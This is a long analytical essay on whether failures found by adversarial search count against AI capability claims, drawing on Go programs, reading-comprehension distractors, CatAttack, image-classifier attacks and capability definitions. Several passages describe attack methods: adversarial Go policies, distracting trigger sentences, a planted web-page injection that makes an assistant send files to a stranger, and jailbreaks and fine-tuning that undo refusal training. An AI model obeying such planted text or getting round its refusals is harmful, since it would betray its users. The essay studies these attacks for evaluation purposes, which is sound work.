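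A defender of the view can answer by counting fewer failures. A loss to a perfect opponent is weak evidence against a capability claim, because everybody would lose. A failure that ordinary players would have avoided is stronger evidence, and so is one that took little effort to find. Timbers and colleagues suggest judging a player's strength by how much training an opponent needs to exploit it.

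### Three definitions of robustness

Tseng and colleagues turned these ideas into definitions. They call a system human robust if letting a person take over at the right moments could not improve its results. In the more exact version, a hypothetical observer who knows everything may ask a person of ordinary skill to make some of the system's decisions. The system fails if the person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better outcome. The phrase "ordinary skill" comes from patent law. A stricter version could use a professional or a world champion instead.

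The definition's conditions exclude cases that should not count. The person has to do better consistently, because anyone can make a lucky move. They also have to do it on purpose. Some beginners rush to capture stones that are already lost, which may block an attack by accident, but they would stop once they understood the game better. The definition also applies only to a stated set of opponents. Otherwise one could invent an all-powerful opponent that resigns whenever it detects a human at the board, and no machine could pass.

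No Go program that Tseng and colleagues tested meets even the weakest version. An amateur can defend against the attacks almost every time, by capturing the group inside the ring or by keeping the two stones.

This answers the objection that no program could pass. A program can still be human robust if it loses to a stronger one, as long as no person could have improved on its moves. Morse suspects that KataGo has many more weaknesses, most of them harder for people to understand than the ring. Those would count only where a person would have made a better choice.

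It remains a severe test. The observer picks the moment, so a player who would lose a hundred straight games to KataGo can expose a failure by correcting a single stretch of play. Tseng and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people who had to pick their own moments would need either to foresee the program's failures or to play better than it throughout, and that nobody could meet the second requirement against a program that is sometimes superhuman. In their summary, a system is "consistently superhuman" if its worst performance beats average human performance, a standard that a human champion might not meet.

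Training-compute robustness is the least computing power needed to train an adversary that beats a program at least as often as a chosen win rate, using no more computation per move than the program does. An attacker could repeat the program's own training and expect to win half the games, so at a 50% win rate the figure can't exceed the computing power used in that training. With white-box access, the figure at that win rate is zero because the attacker can copy the weights. The adversary that won 75% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network at 4,096 visits took 9% as much computing power to train as the network did.

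Such figures are upper limits, since a better method might find an attack with less effort. A high figure may therefore reflect a poor search. For example, Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary against a poker player that calls every bet, and the adversary achieved only 69% of the exploitability found by exact calculation.

An attack that takes a lot of computing power to find can still be easy to use. Including the original adversary's training, the attack on the transformer-based Go program took more than four times as much computing power as the program's own training. Yet Pelrine found this program the easiest to beat by hand.

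Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a program's results against an adversary improve as the program searches more. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues measured how fast each program improved against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. All the defended programs needed more search to overcome their strongest adversary than to overcome the copy, which suggests that they were poor at correcting this kind of mistake.

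A program can be robust by one definition but not by another. The gift attack took only 6% as much computing power to train as the network it beat, and any amateur could have avoided the loss, so it counts against both training-compute robustness and human robustness. But deeper search largely defeated it, so someone who runs KataGo with plenty of search has less reason to worry about it than about the rings.

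### Published definitions of "superhuman"

Most definitions of "superhuman" don't cover worst-case performance. Wang and colleagues treat KataGo as superhuman once its Elo rating passes that of the highest-rated human. At 512 visits, they put it at least 500 Elo points ahead of that player and call it strongly superhuman. Under the Elo formula, a 500-point lead predicts a score of about 95% in a match. But ratings come from ordinary games, so an opponent trained to exploit one program hardly affects them.

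AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* opens its entry on the superhuman level with AlphaGo's win in a May 2017 match. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind define superhuman systems as those that outperform all humans. One of their examples is AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo follows. A system can meet either definition by beating the best human players, and neither requires a search for the opponent against which the system would do worst.

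By these standards, KataGo was superhuman when Pelrine beat it, and the essay's title is wrong. Morse still calls it "100% superhuman". The 2026 match fits that description, because the strongest player in the world lost one of the three games despite a head start worth about 18 points. But by the human-robustness standard, no version that Tseng and colleagues tested was consistently superhuman.

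Some of the people closest to the work now qualify the word "superhuman". In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (July 2024), Gleave said that the researchers had "started saying 'typically superhuman'". David Wu said in the same article that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

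## The view that competence survives such failures

A program that is superhuman on average but not in the worst case may still encode a great deal of knowledge about Go. Some psychologists and AI researchers think that finding a failure reveals little about that knowledge, because even a very able player, reader or mathematician will fail under some conditions if someone searches hard enough for them.

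### Performance and competence

Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in linguistics in the 1960s. Native speakers sometimes say "I swimmed" although they know the past tense of "swim", and they get lost in sentences with several nested clauses because their working memory runs out. A person who speaks only English also fails to follow a conversation in Mandarin, but that person lacks the knowledge. Observers cannot tell from a failure alone whether the speaker lacks the knowledge or has it and failed to apply it.

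Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers comparing people with machines have neglected the distinction between performance and competence. Psychologists who study infants and animals rely on it. Babies drop their toys with no apparent concern for gravity, but in a puppet show they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They seem to know that things fall, but their poor motor control hides it. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing removed the physical obstacle, this failure was much better evidence that he lacked the ability than his failure to speak.

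Firestone draws three rules for fair comparisons from experiments, most of them on image classifiers:

- Give the machine human limits. Programs that beat people at video games may see the whole map at once and react faster than any person can, which could explain some of their strange play.
- Give people the machine's limits. A typical classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it can't answer that a pattern looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one. A person in the comparison should have to choose from the same list.
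- Match the ability under test, even if the tasks then differ. Psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money, because paying both in dollars would not test the same thing.

In one of Firestone's examples, many classifiers label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant", while people see a cat. When researchers trained classifiers on pictures in which texture did not reveal the right label, the classifiers relied on shape. Firestone takes this to mean that the networks could classify by shape all along, but their earlier training had not required it. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the puppet show, because the infants already had the knowledge, whereas the networks received new training and may have learned something new from it.

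Applying the rules can also confirm that an ability is missing. Nine networks of a common type learned to judge whether one shape encloses another, but they stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Sharper human eyesight doesn't explain the gap, people and networks chose between the same two labels, and even ducklings can do similar tasks. Firestone concludes that these networks lacked the ability.

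This test gives different results for the two attacks on KataGo. Deeper search largely defeated the gift attack, and a mistake that KataGo avoids when it has more time looks like a limit on performance. But even very deep search did not always protect KataGo from the ring attack. If Wu's double-counting explanation is right, KataGo lacks a piece of Go knowledge that most amateurs have. A defender can accept this and reply that the missing piece is small, since large rings in real danger are rare in normal games.

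### Suitable conditions

The philosopher Ernest Sosa gives a more exact account of competence in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007) and *Judgment and Agency* (2015). For Sosa, a competence is a disposition to succeed when one tries, in suitable conditions. He says success depends on three things, which for a driver are an underlying skill (the seat), being awake and sober (the shape) and a dry, well-lit road (the situation). A driver keeps the skill while asleep or skidding on an oil slick. An accident on the oil is therefore poor evidence about the driver.

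Whether a found failure counts against a competence then depends on whether the adversary's input falls within the suitable conditions. Sosa discusses a similar case, in which a person looks at a red surface in white light and correctly judges that it is red. Unknown to the person, a prankster controls both the surface and the lamp, and could just as easily have shone red light on a white surface. Sosa holds that the judgement still comes from competence, even though it could easily have been wrong. If the prankster had used the red light, the person would have been wrong, but nobody would have concluded that the person couldn't see colours.

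Photographs that a search has altered pixel by pixel resemble the red lamp, but legal moves in Go do not, because answering them is part of the game. Maths problems with an irrelevant sentence fall somewhere in between. Such problems appear in schoolbooks and in the messages people write to chatbots, but few of these problems contain a sentence that somebody chose because it misleads.

If a system's defenders may call any input unsuitable after the system fails on it, no failure will count against any competence. They therefore have to state the suitable conditions before the search for failures begins. For Sosa, which conditions matter depends largely on the interests of the community that uses the word "competence", so a Go club and a bank may reasonably set different ones.

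### Tests made of failures

A separate argument concerns how testers select their cases. When language models began to reach top marks on the standard tests, testers increasingly kept only the questions that some existing model got wrong, instead of sampling questions from a domain. The resulting test is always hard for current models, but Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that it hides the abilities it should measure, because it may leave out skills that the task requires and the model already has. They add that anyone could build such a test for any imperfect model by collecting its errors.

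An invented example shows the effect. Model A answers 99% of reading questions correctly and model B answers 80%. A tester keeps only the questions that A gets wrong. On this test A scores 0% by construction, and B's score is

*P*(B is right, given that A is wrong).

If the two models' errors are unrelated, B scores 80% and appears far better than A. But questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, so B would score below 80%, though still above A, the better model. Bowman and Dahl worry that this rewards researchers for building models that are different without being better.

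People would do no better on tests built this way. Bowman and Dahl cite a study that found about 20% of examples significantly ambiguous in tests of whether one sentence follows from another. For example, if Ed ate a burrito, most Americans would probably say he did not eat a sandwich, but some regulators have said that a burrito is a sandwich. A careful reader will disagree with the majority on some of these examples, and a tester could collect the disagreements into an exam on which that reader scores zero. In his talk slides, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as a measure of performance. He still recommends the method for analysing how a model behaves, and thinks it is promising for collecting training data and for comparing the robustness of a known set of models.

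The argument applies fully to an automated adversary when the tester reports a failure rate on the same inputs that the search selected. It is weaker when the search produces a general method that the tester then tries on new cases. The win rates of KataGo's adversary, for example, come from new games, including those the adversary lost. The search selected the opponent, which is a reason not to treat these rates as KataGo's usual loss rate, but it did not guarantee the result of any game.

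### Jia and Liang's distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017) carried out one of the first such searches on language systems in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They used SQuAD, a test in which a system reads a paragraph and answers a question by picking out a phrase. Their program altered the question slightly, for example by swapping names and numbers for similar ones, made up an answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and the researchers added the statement to the end of the paragraph. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and a system correctly answered John Elway. After the researchers added a sentence about the jersey number of a quarterback named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system answered Jeff Dean.

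In the version called AddSent, the researchers tried several candidate sentences on the system and kept the most damaging one. In AddOneSent, they added a random candidate without testing it on the system. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, compares the score of the best system from 2017 with those of two later ones. The scores, out of 100, measure how much a system's answers overlap with the correct ones.

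| System | Year | Original test | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |

ReasoNet lost 31 points to a single sentence picked at random from the candidates, so most of its weakness did not depend on trying out sentences on it. Two years later, the error on both altered tests had fallen by about half, though XLNet still lost 20 points on AddSent. Bowman knew of no results for newer systems but saw no reason to assume that they would fail in the same way or as often.

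Bowman found widely cited papers that used the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems", although the systems Jia and Liang tested predated the pretraining methods behind all modern language models. He calls this underclaiming, which means implying that the best systems are less capable than they are. He also randomly sampled ten papers that analysed pretrained models at a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model with a nearly identical interface scored 96%. Readers of those papers would therefore have judged new systems partly by the weaknesses of older ones.

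Bowman blamed the field's reaction against hype. When he shared a draft online, one reader accepted his criticism of the individual papers but not this diagnosis. The reader wrote that authors in many fields make existing methods look bad so that their own will look better, and that they copy citations without checking them. One of the papers on Bowman's list cited Jia and Liang to introduce a new method meant to solve the problem, which fits poorly with Bowman's explanation. Bowman conceded that his framing was "a little bit too charitable" to some of the authors, and said that covering these other motives would have taken much more space.

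The reader's explanation gives more reason for caution about published failures, because researchers will always want to show that their new method solves a problem, while resistance to hype might fade as systems improve. Bowman asks authors who report a failure to say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether somebody built the test to trick that model or one like it.

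### CatAttack

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, ignore irrelevant sentences. They used an automated search called CatAttack to look for sentences that would mislead a model when added to any maths problem.

Searching for failures in a reasoning model is slow and expensive, so the researchers searched against DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model that does not reason at length. GPT-4o added words before or after a problem, checked that the problem had not changed, and revised its attempt up to 20 times. A third model judged the answers. Of 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 had solved, it failed on altered versions of 574. The researchers then gave those 574 altered problems to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which got 114 wrong.

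They checked the 114 by hand. Only 60% of the altered problems kept their original meaning, and R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those. Just under half of the attack's apparent successes were real errors on an unchanged problem. The rest came from faulty alterations or faulty marking, but an automatic count would have included them as the model's errors.

The researchers selected three problem-independent sentences from the real errors: a reminder to save at least 20% of one's earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question of whether the answer could be around 175. They added these to 225 newly sampled problems. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and the error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose to 8%, about 2.8 times its usual rate.

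These are the paper's headline figures, and they overstate the effect. They count a failure whenever any of the three sentences worked. If the 1.5% is R1's error rate on a single attempt, three attempts with no added sentence would produce at least one error in

1 − 0.985³ ≈ 4.4%

of cases, provided the errors were independent. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%. Real errors cluster on the hard problems, so three plain attempts would do less damage than this, but much of the reported tripling could come from counting three tries against one. The figures for single sentences are a fairer guide. The reminder about saving multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7 and the question about 175 doubled it. The cat fact left it unchanged, although the paper's abstract says that this sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

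Even at face value, the results show that R1 solved more than 95% of the problems under attack. Some of the errors also look like competent answers to a different question. In one problem, Kim spends $25,000 on opening a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and recovers the cost in ten months, so her monthly revenue must be $4,000. With the reminder about saving added, the model answered $4,625, which is the revenue Kim would need if she set aside a fifth of her profit and recovered the cost from the rest. The model seems to have taken the reminder as part of the problem and then done the arithmetic correctly.

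That excuse does not apply to the error with the cat fact. The problem asked for the chance of at least ten heads in twelve coin flips, given that the first two are heads. The right answer is 7/128, but with the cat fact added the model gave 7/32, which is four times too high, as if it had allowed for the first two heads twice. In a geometry problem with the question about 175 attached, R1 wrote seven times as much as before and ran into a contradiction. It then settled on 175 because "the problem suggests the answer could be around 175". R1 had solved the same problem without that hint, though a student who was stuck might well take it too.

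The added sentences also made the models slower. R1's answers at least doubled in length 16% of the time, and those of OpenAI's o1 did so 10% of the time. A longer answer that still ends correctly is a clear case of impaired performance with intact competence, though the extra computing time costs money.

### Distractors in 2026

Several groups have tested newer models on problems containing irrelevant material. *QMFOL* (2026) added up to 20 irrelevant rules to logic puzzles.

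| Model | Accuracy with no distractors | Accuracy with 20 distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.1% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1% | 54.7% |

The strongest models lost hardly anything when they could reason first. GPT-5.4 lost less than 2 points in that condition and 13 when it had to answer at once, as one would expect if distraction limits performance and time to reason removes that limit. Weaker models lost more. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, lost 26 points, and in a control test the extra length of the text accounted for only about one of them.

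In the best-known study of distractors in maths, researchers at Apple reported in 2024 that adding one irrelevant clause to school problems reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63%. They concluded that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Because the original clauses were never published, Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, and accuracy fell about as far as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged that only 117 of the 945 new clauses were irrelevant. On problems with those 117 clauses, no model's accuracy fell by more than two percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

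The essay concludes that the models had made a reasonable guess that the extra information mattered. This is convincing for some clauses. If a problem says that three of a player's baskets later turned out to be worth two points instead of three, the total should change. Other rejected clauses are less ambiguous, such as a remark that the same bags held eight kilograms last season. No people took the test, so nobody knows how many would have been misled. Having a language model remove the clauses it finds ambiguous may also remove the ones language models get wrong, which is Bowman and Dahl's selection problem in reverse. When Opus 4.6 did the sorting, it kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, but the losses again disappeared, so the result does not depend on one strict judge.

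Two other studies found larger losses. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), unrelated documents in the prompt reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score across eleven tests by 7.6%, and unrelated chat reduced it by 19.3%. In *DAGGER* (2026), reasoning models, the best of which was the small Qwen 3-8B, lost 14 to 20 points on Bengali maths problems with distractors. Defenders of the competence view can point out that these were not the strongest models of their time, but they can't call the conditions unsuitable, because old chat and stray documents are normal in everyday use.

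All four tests used material that somebody wrote or randomly sampled. None searched for inputs that would make the tested model fail, so they are better evidence of average-case than worst-case performance.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked inside a model to find where a distractor causes errors. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. In their example problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. According to Qu and Gomes, the model solves this in four steps, each in its own range of the network's layers. It first discards the story and keeps the quantities and their relations, then plans the operations, (*x* − *y* − *z*) × *u*, then fills in the numbers, and finally computes 18.

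To locate the planning step, Qu and Gomes took pairs of problems that differed by one operation and copied the network's internal activity from one problem into the other, layer by layer. Copying the activity in early layers changed the outcome completely. By layer 36 the effect had fallen to about a fifth, so the plan was apparently fixed by then. An irrelevant clause disrupted this step through a small set of attention heads, which move information between words. Some of these heads pushed the model towards the wrong plan, and others pushed against it. Strengthening the second group let the model solve 51% of the problems that the clause had made it fail, without any new training.

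In half of the failures, the network contained what it needed for the right answer, and changing one setting revealed this. The other half remain unexplained. One could also argue that choosing which numbers to use is the hardest part of a word problem, so a model that plans badly when the problem includes an unneeded number has only part of the skill.

### When the failure shows what the system learned

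Critics of the competence view explain such failures differently. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) cites work that traces them to a shallow dependence on particular words instead of stable abstract reasoning. On this account, the system fails because it was relying on a superficial cue all along, not because something interfered with its knowledge. The search found that cue and put it where it leads to the wrong answer.

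Some experiments support this directly. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), researchers identified the words a question-answering model relied on and used them to write phrases that added nothing to the question. Four such phrases together reduced its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Equally empty phrases made of words the model did not rely on reduced it only to 27.1%. If distraction in general caused the errors, both sets should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes an automated search that found misleading word sequences for reading tests. These sequences contained words like "because", which often comes just before the answer to a "why" question, so a system can score well by looking for "because" without following the paragraph.

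Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made the most influential version of this case in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Take a task with two classes, and let the label *y* be +1 or −1. A feature *f* is any function that turns an image *x* into a number. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, that is, if

the expected value of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero.

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an adversary has made the worst permitted change *δ* to each image:

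the expected value of the lowest *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) is above zero.

Many features could predict the label on ordinary images even though an adversary could reverse them with changes too small for a person to notice. Training only for accuracy does not penalize a classifier for using them.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered ordinary training images so that a classifier assigned each one to a randomly chosen wrong class, then relabelled each image with that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, with dogs labelled "ship" and ships labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier only on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. It scored about 63% on a standard ten-class test, where guessing gets 10%. Since the visible content of the training images didn't match their labels, the invisible changes must have carried real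 information about what ships and cats look like.

This makes it harder to compare a failure found by an automated adversary to a slip of the tongue. A speaker who says "I swimmed" has departed from a rule they know, but the fooled classifier has applied the same rule that gives it the right answer on normal photographs.

In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner accepts that the networks may be detecting patterns that predict the label and that people can't see, but he draws a different lesson from this. Some of these patterns may be real properties of the world that human perception misses, in which case using them gives the network information that people lack. Others may be artefacts, produced by the way a network processes its input. Buckner compares them to lens flare. The streaks in a photograph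 come from the way light interacts with the lens. They aren't objects in the scene or signs of a broken camera, and someone who understands them can use them to work out where the sun was. He concludes that researchers need a theory of such artefacts before they can decide which of a network's patterns to trust.

Buckner's response allows that the system is competent, but perhaps not in the way its makers intended. A classifier that uses invisible patterns has a real disposition to succeed, in Sosa's sense, wherever those patterns accompany the right label. The patterns might accompany it only in photographs from one collection, just as the word "because" might mark the answer only in one style of test question. Accuracy on more questions from the same source can't show whether the cue works elsewhere, since those questions will contain it too. Testing on photographs from other cameras and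 questions by other writers would be better, and doesn't require an adversary.

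## The view that it depends on the claim

On a third view, a failure found by an automated adversary counts against a capability claim only if the claim covers the conditions in which the failure arose. For example, a classifier that relies on patterns people can't see may still read 98% of ordinary digits correctly. If its maker claims only that, an image altered to fool the classifier is no evidence against the claim, but one such image would refute a claim that nobody can trick it.

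### "It can do X"

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. The company withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated one paper's argument and a construction that the other two depended on. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 14 more papers that needed repairs and reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model made at least partial progress on about 9% of those and fully solved roughly 6%, or 63% of the 372.

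The model therefore failed far more often than it succeeded, but it can still prove research-level theorems. About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A proof that passes this check is valid even if the model makes errors elsewhere. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code.

The check supports only the statement written in the code, which may differ from the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A Lean version that carelessly allows zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main result. One of those papers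 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. The code shows that the model can prove the corollary, while the evidence for the full conjecture is the written argument.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, explain why failures elsewhere leave a "can" claim standing. On their account, a model can do X if

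there is some set of background conditions in which, reliably, when the model tries to do X, it succeeds.

Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and how the software picks each next word. A model "tries" to do X, in their sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. The definition requires success only in some conditions, so failure in others does not refute a capability claim. Their running example is Kevin, an imaginary man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He still has this ability when he is distracted or the room is dark. A critic who wants to show that a model can't do X has to argue that it would fail in all suitable conditions, and one failure is a very small part of that argument.

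A model can also give correct answers without having the capability being tested. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word at random. With enough luck it would answer any question correctly, but nobody would say it can answer questions. A model told to reply "57" to everything will be right when someone asks for 23 + 34, and Kevin may have memorised the vases in the test. Harding and Sharadin therefore suggest changing the input in two ways. If the model is really adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the tester writes "plus" instead of "+".

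Their evaluation procedure discards outputs that fail this test before counting successes. Suppose a remark about cats changes a model's answer to a maths problem. By the test, the model was not trying to solve the problem, so the procedure ignores the wrong answer. A developer could use this to exclude many of the failures an adversary finds. But the procedure also ignores the right answer to the original problem, because an irrelevant remark changed it, so the developer would have little evidence of ability. Harding and Sharadin warn against ascribing an ability to a model that tries on only a narrow range of questions. They also count only changes that the model could encounter where people will use it.

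### "It usually does X"

When a claim is about average-case performance, a tester should not count inputs found by an adversarial search in the failure rate. If users send one such input once in every million uses, it can cause at most one failure per million uses. The input matters more if it belongs to a large class of inputs that fail for the same reason, but then the evidence against the claim is how often users send inputs from that class.

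Merely finding a failure tells us even less about a system's capability. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work by some of the same researchers on an artificial dataset. In that work, an adversary could reliably find errors even when the model erred on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs. A strong enough search may therefore find failures in an excellent system as well as a mediocre one.

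Repeating ordinary tasks does provide evidence about what a model "usually" does. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. They explicitly left out adversarial attacks. They ran each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail at random 20% of the time.

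One of their measures is how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at the same task. If *s* is the share of runs that succeed, the score for the task is

(2*s* − 1)².

An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the measure is meant to be separate from ability.

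An agent that succeeds on 80% of runs, each independent of the others, illustrates the difference from a "can" claim. In five runs, it will succeed at least once 99.97% of the time, but all five times only 33% of the time. Someone who asks whether the agent can do the task would reasonably describe it differently from someone who needs the task done every day.

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on customer service tasks and almost none on general tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with broken tools, but several did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Two sets of tasks are a narrow base for conclusions about agents in general. The results are still better evidence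 against the claim "this agent usually does what you ask" than an attack would be, because the agents failed under conditions that any customer could create by accident.

Some systems have attackers among their ordinary users, and then the average has to include them. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, uses a section of his own to argue that assuming an attacker is never present is usually too optimistic, and assuming one is always present is too pessimistic. If attackers send a share *q* of the inputs, the expected failure rate is

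(1 − *q*) × (rate on ordinary inputs) + *q* × (rate under attack).

Many defences lower the second rate but raise the first. Such a defence is worth having only if

*q* > *a* / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is the rise in ordinary failures and *b* is the fall in failures under attack. In the paper's example, which compares image classifiers, one defence pays off only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. That threshold implies that the defence prevented about 13 failures under attack for each one it added on the same number of ordinary inputs. Whether a found failure should matter to the average thus depends on a fact about the users, which no amount of searching in a laboratory can supply.

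### "It does X better than people"

Most published definitions of "superhuman" compare a system with the best people but don't specify how much those people may prepare. Whether KataGo qualifies depends on how much preparation is allowed. The 2022 program was far stronger than any professional who had never seen the cyclic attack, but it lost almost every game to Pelrine, who had studied the adversary.

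Developers can also prepare a program for its opponents. Go professionals study each other's games and adjust their play, and KataGo's developers did something similar when they trained it on ring positions. A match in which the program stays fixed while its opponent studies it for months is therefore a different contest from one in which both sides may adapt. Anyone who claims that KataGo is better than people should state which contest they mean and whether the people may use a computer to prepare.

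Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing two models by giving each the conditions in which it does best, since identical conditions might handicap one of them. In Go, this method would favour the program, because the ring positions would be set aside. The method suits a comparison of abilities, such as finding good moves in a given set of positions, better than it suits a match, where each player tries to create the conditions in which the other does worst. A failure found by an adversary refutes the claim about matches if the rules of the match allowed the preparation used to find it.

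### "It will not do Y"

Suppose a developer says that an assistant will not send files to a stranger, whatever is on the web pages it reads. A tester then plants text on a page, and the assistant sends a stranger a file. The claim is false, even if the assistant had ignored a million earlier attempts. The developer may fix the assistant and make the same claim about the new version, but that claim needs its own test. If the tester had logged in as the user and asked for the file, the result would not refute the claim, which covers only attacks through web pages.

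Stating the limits on the attacker is therefore part of making the claim. In more than fifty papers on defending classifiers, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would face these limits and found no convincing case. The usual example was a stop sign with subtle markings that make a self-driving car misread it, but someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match does have to get past an automatic copyright filter, but they can crop the video or make other obvious changes, because viewers will put up with these as long as they can follow the fight.

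Gilmer and colleagues ask that security papers describe an attacker's realistic options and motivate them with at least one real system. They illustrate the reason with a classifier of handwritten digits that used the best defence then available. Nobody had broken this defence under the usual rule, which limited how much an attacker could change each pixel. When they dropped that rule and altered only the background, the classifier got every image wrong, though the digits were still readable. In another attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, and typically needed about six tries to find a line that caused an error.

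The defence still withstood small changes, as claimed, but it would not have helped anyone who needed to recognise images that an attacker had altered. A developer can always make the claim "it will not do Y" harder to refute by assuming a weaker attacker, but each such restriction makes the claim less useful.

In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered inputs and hopes that the classifier will get one wrong. Against a classifier with a 2% error rate, this takes 50 tries on average. Defences that make a classifier less accurate on ordinary images leave it more exposed to this attack. A maker who reports any errors on ordinary inputs has therefore conceded that the classifier will sometimes be wrong, and can claim only that attackers cannot make it wrong more often or in some particular way.

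Goodfellow puts less weight on the overall number of errors. He argues that, for security, it also matters whether an error is easy to find, repeatable and shared by many models. He also defends research on small changes as basic science, since it may reveal how neural networks work even if no criminal would use the method. That defence fits the third view well, because a doctored photograph can be good evidence of what a classifier has learned even if researchers can infer little from it about whether a street is safe.

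### Found successes and found failures

People who test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a weapon, often search hard for a success, for example by trying many prompts or giving the model extra training. They tend to treat one clear success as proof that the ability exists. If a developer dismisses a failure that took just as much searching to find, that looks like a double standard.

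The difference comes partly from the logic of the claims. "Can" means that the model succeeds in some conditions, so one good example can establish the claim. "Always" means that it succeeds in all conditions, so one counterexample can refute that claim. A single event may do both. If a model trained to refuse requests for hate speech writes it after a cleverly worded prompt, the output refutes "it will not write hate speech" and supports "it can write hate speech".

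Harding and Sharadin think that safety training of this kind mostly changes how often a model tries to do something harmful, and seldom whether it succeeds when it tries. They point out that the training alters the model relatively little and that a small amount of further training undoes it. If they are right, evaluators have to search for inputs that get past the model's refusals, which would otherwise hide the ability. But evaluators would learn little from that search about how often the model would do harm in normal use.

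A developer who says that a model can prove theorems may set aside a failed proof without applying a double standard. But the developer is being inconsistent if they have also said that the model is reliable, or safe from attack, and they dismiss a failure that falls within those claims.

A single success found by evaluators may be luck, so it does not by itself show that a model has a capability. If a model guesses an answer with a chance of one in a thousand per try, a search with 5,000 tries has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one correct answer. The model still lacks the ability by Harding and Sharadin's definition, which requires reliable success. They add in a footnote that the required level of reliability depends on the capability, because people may worry about even a single instance of some harmful ones, such as producing hate speech.

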